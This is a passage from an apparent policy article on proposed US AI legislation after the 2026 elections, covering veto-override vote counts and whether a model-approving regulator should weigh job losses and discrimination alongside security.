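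Congress may take a while to pass any of these bills. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement on which ideas belong in a final law, or on whether to override the states. President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. This makes SAFE's only Republican sponsor more important than a single sponsor usually is.

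### Security and jobs in one office

A single regulator could consider jobs and fair treatment as well as cyberattacks, but it would probably give cyberattacks more weight. A break-in has a known date and victim and is recorded in logs, whereas a model's effect on wages emerges over years and economists argue about the cause. A Commerce Department office that hired its staff to find security flaws would also be better at that than at other work. The British government narrowed its AI institute's work to security even though the institute had no approvals to decide.

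An approving body arguably shouldn't consider jobs at all. No American agency blocks the sale of a tractor because it will replace farm workers. A regulator that could reject a model because it would replace bookkeepers would have great power over the economy, and threatened professions would lobby it. Unemployment insurance, retraining and taxes are better tools for dealing with job losses, and they don't require anyone to predict the effect of one model.

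That argument is weaker for discrimination, because unfair treatment may come from a fault in the model itself, which perhaps only the developer can fix. The argument also doesn't justify leaving the Labor Department uninformed. Congress could let the department comment on a model before release and require the regulator to publish a reply, similar to the rule for pesticide regulations. In the bookkeeping case, this wouldn't stop the launch, but it would give officials some months to prepare for 400,000 claims.

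It is unclear who would write such a rule. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders have been lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. If the leaders succeed, the members who know most about employment may have to add the rule to another committee's safety bill.
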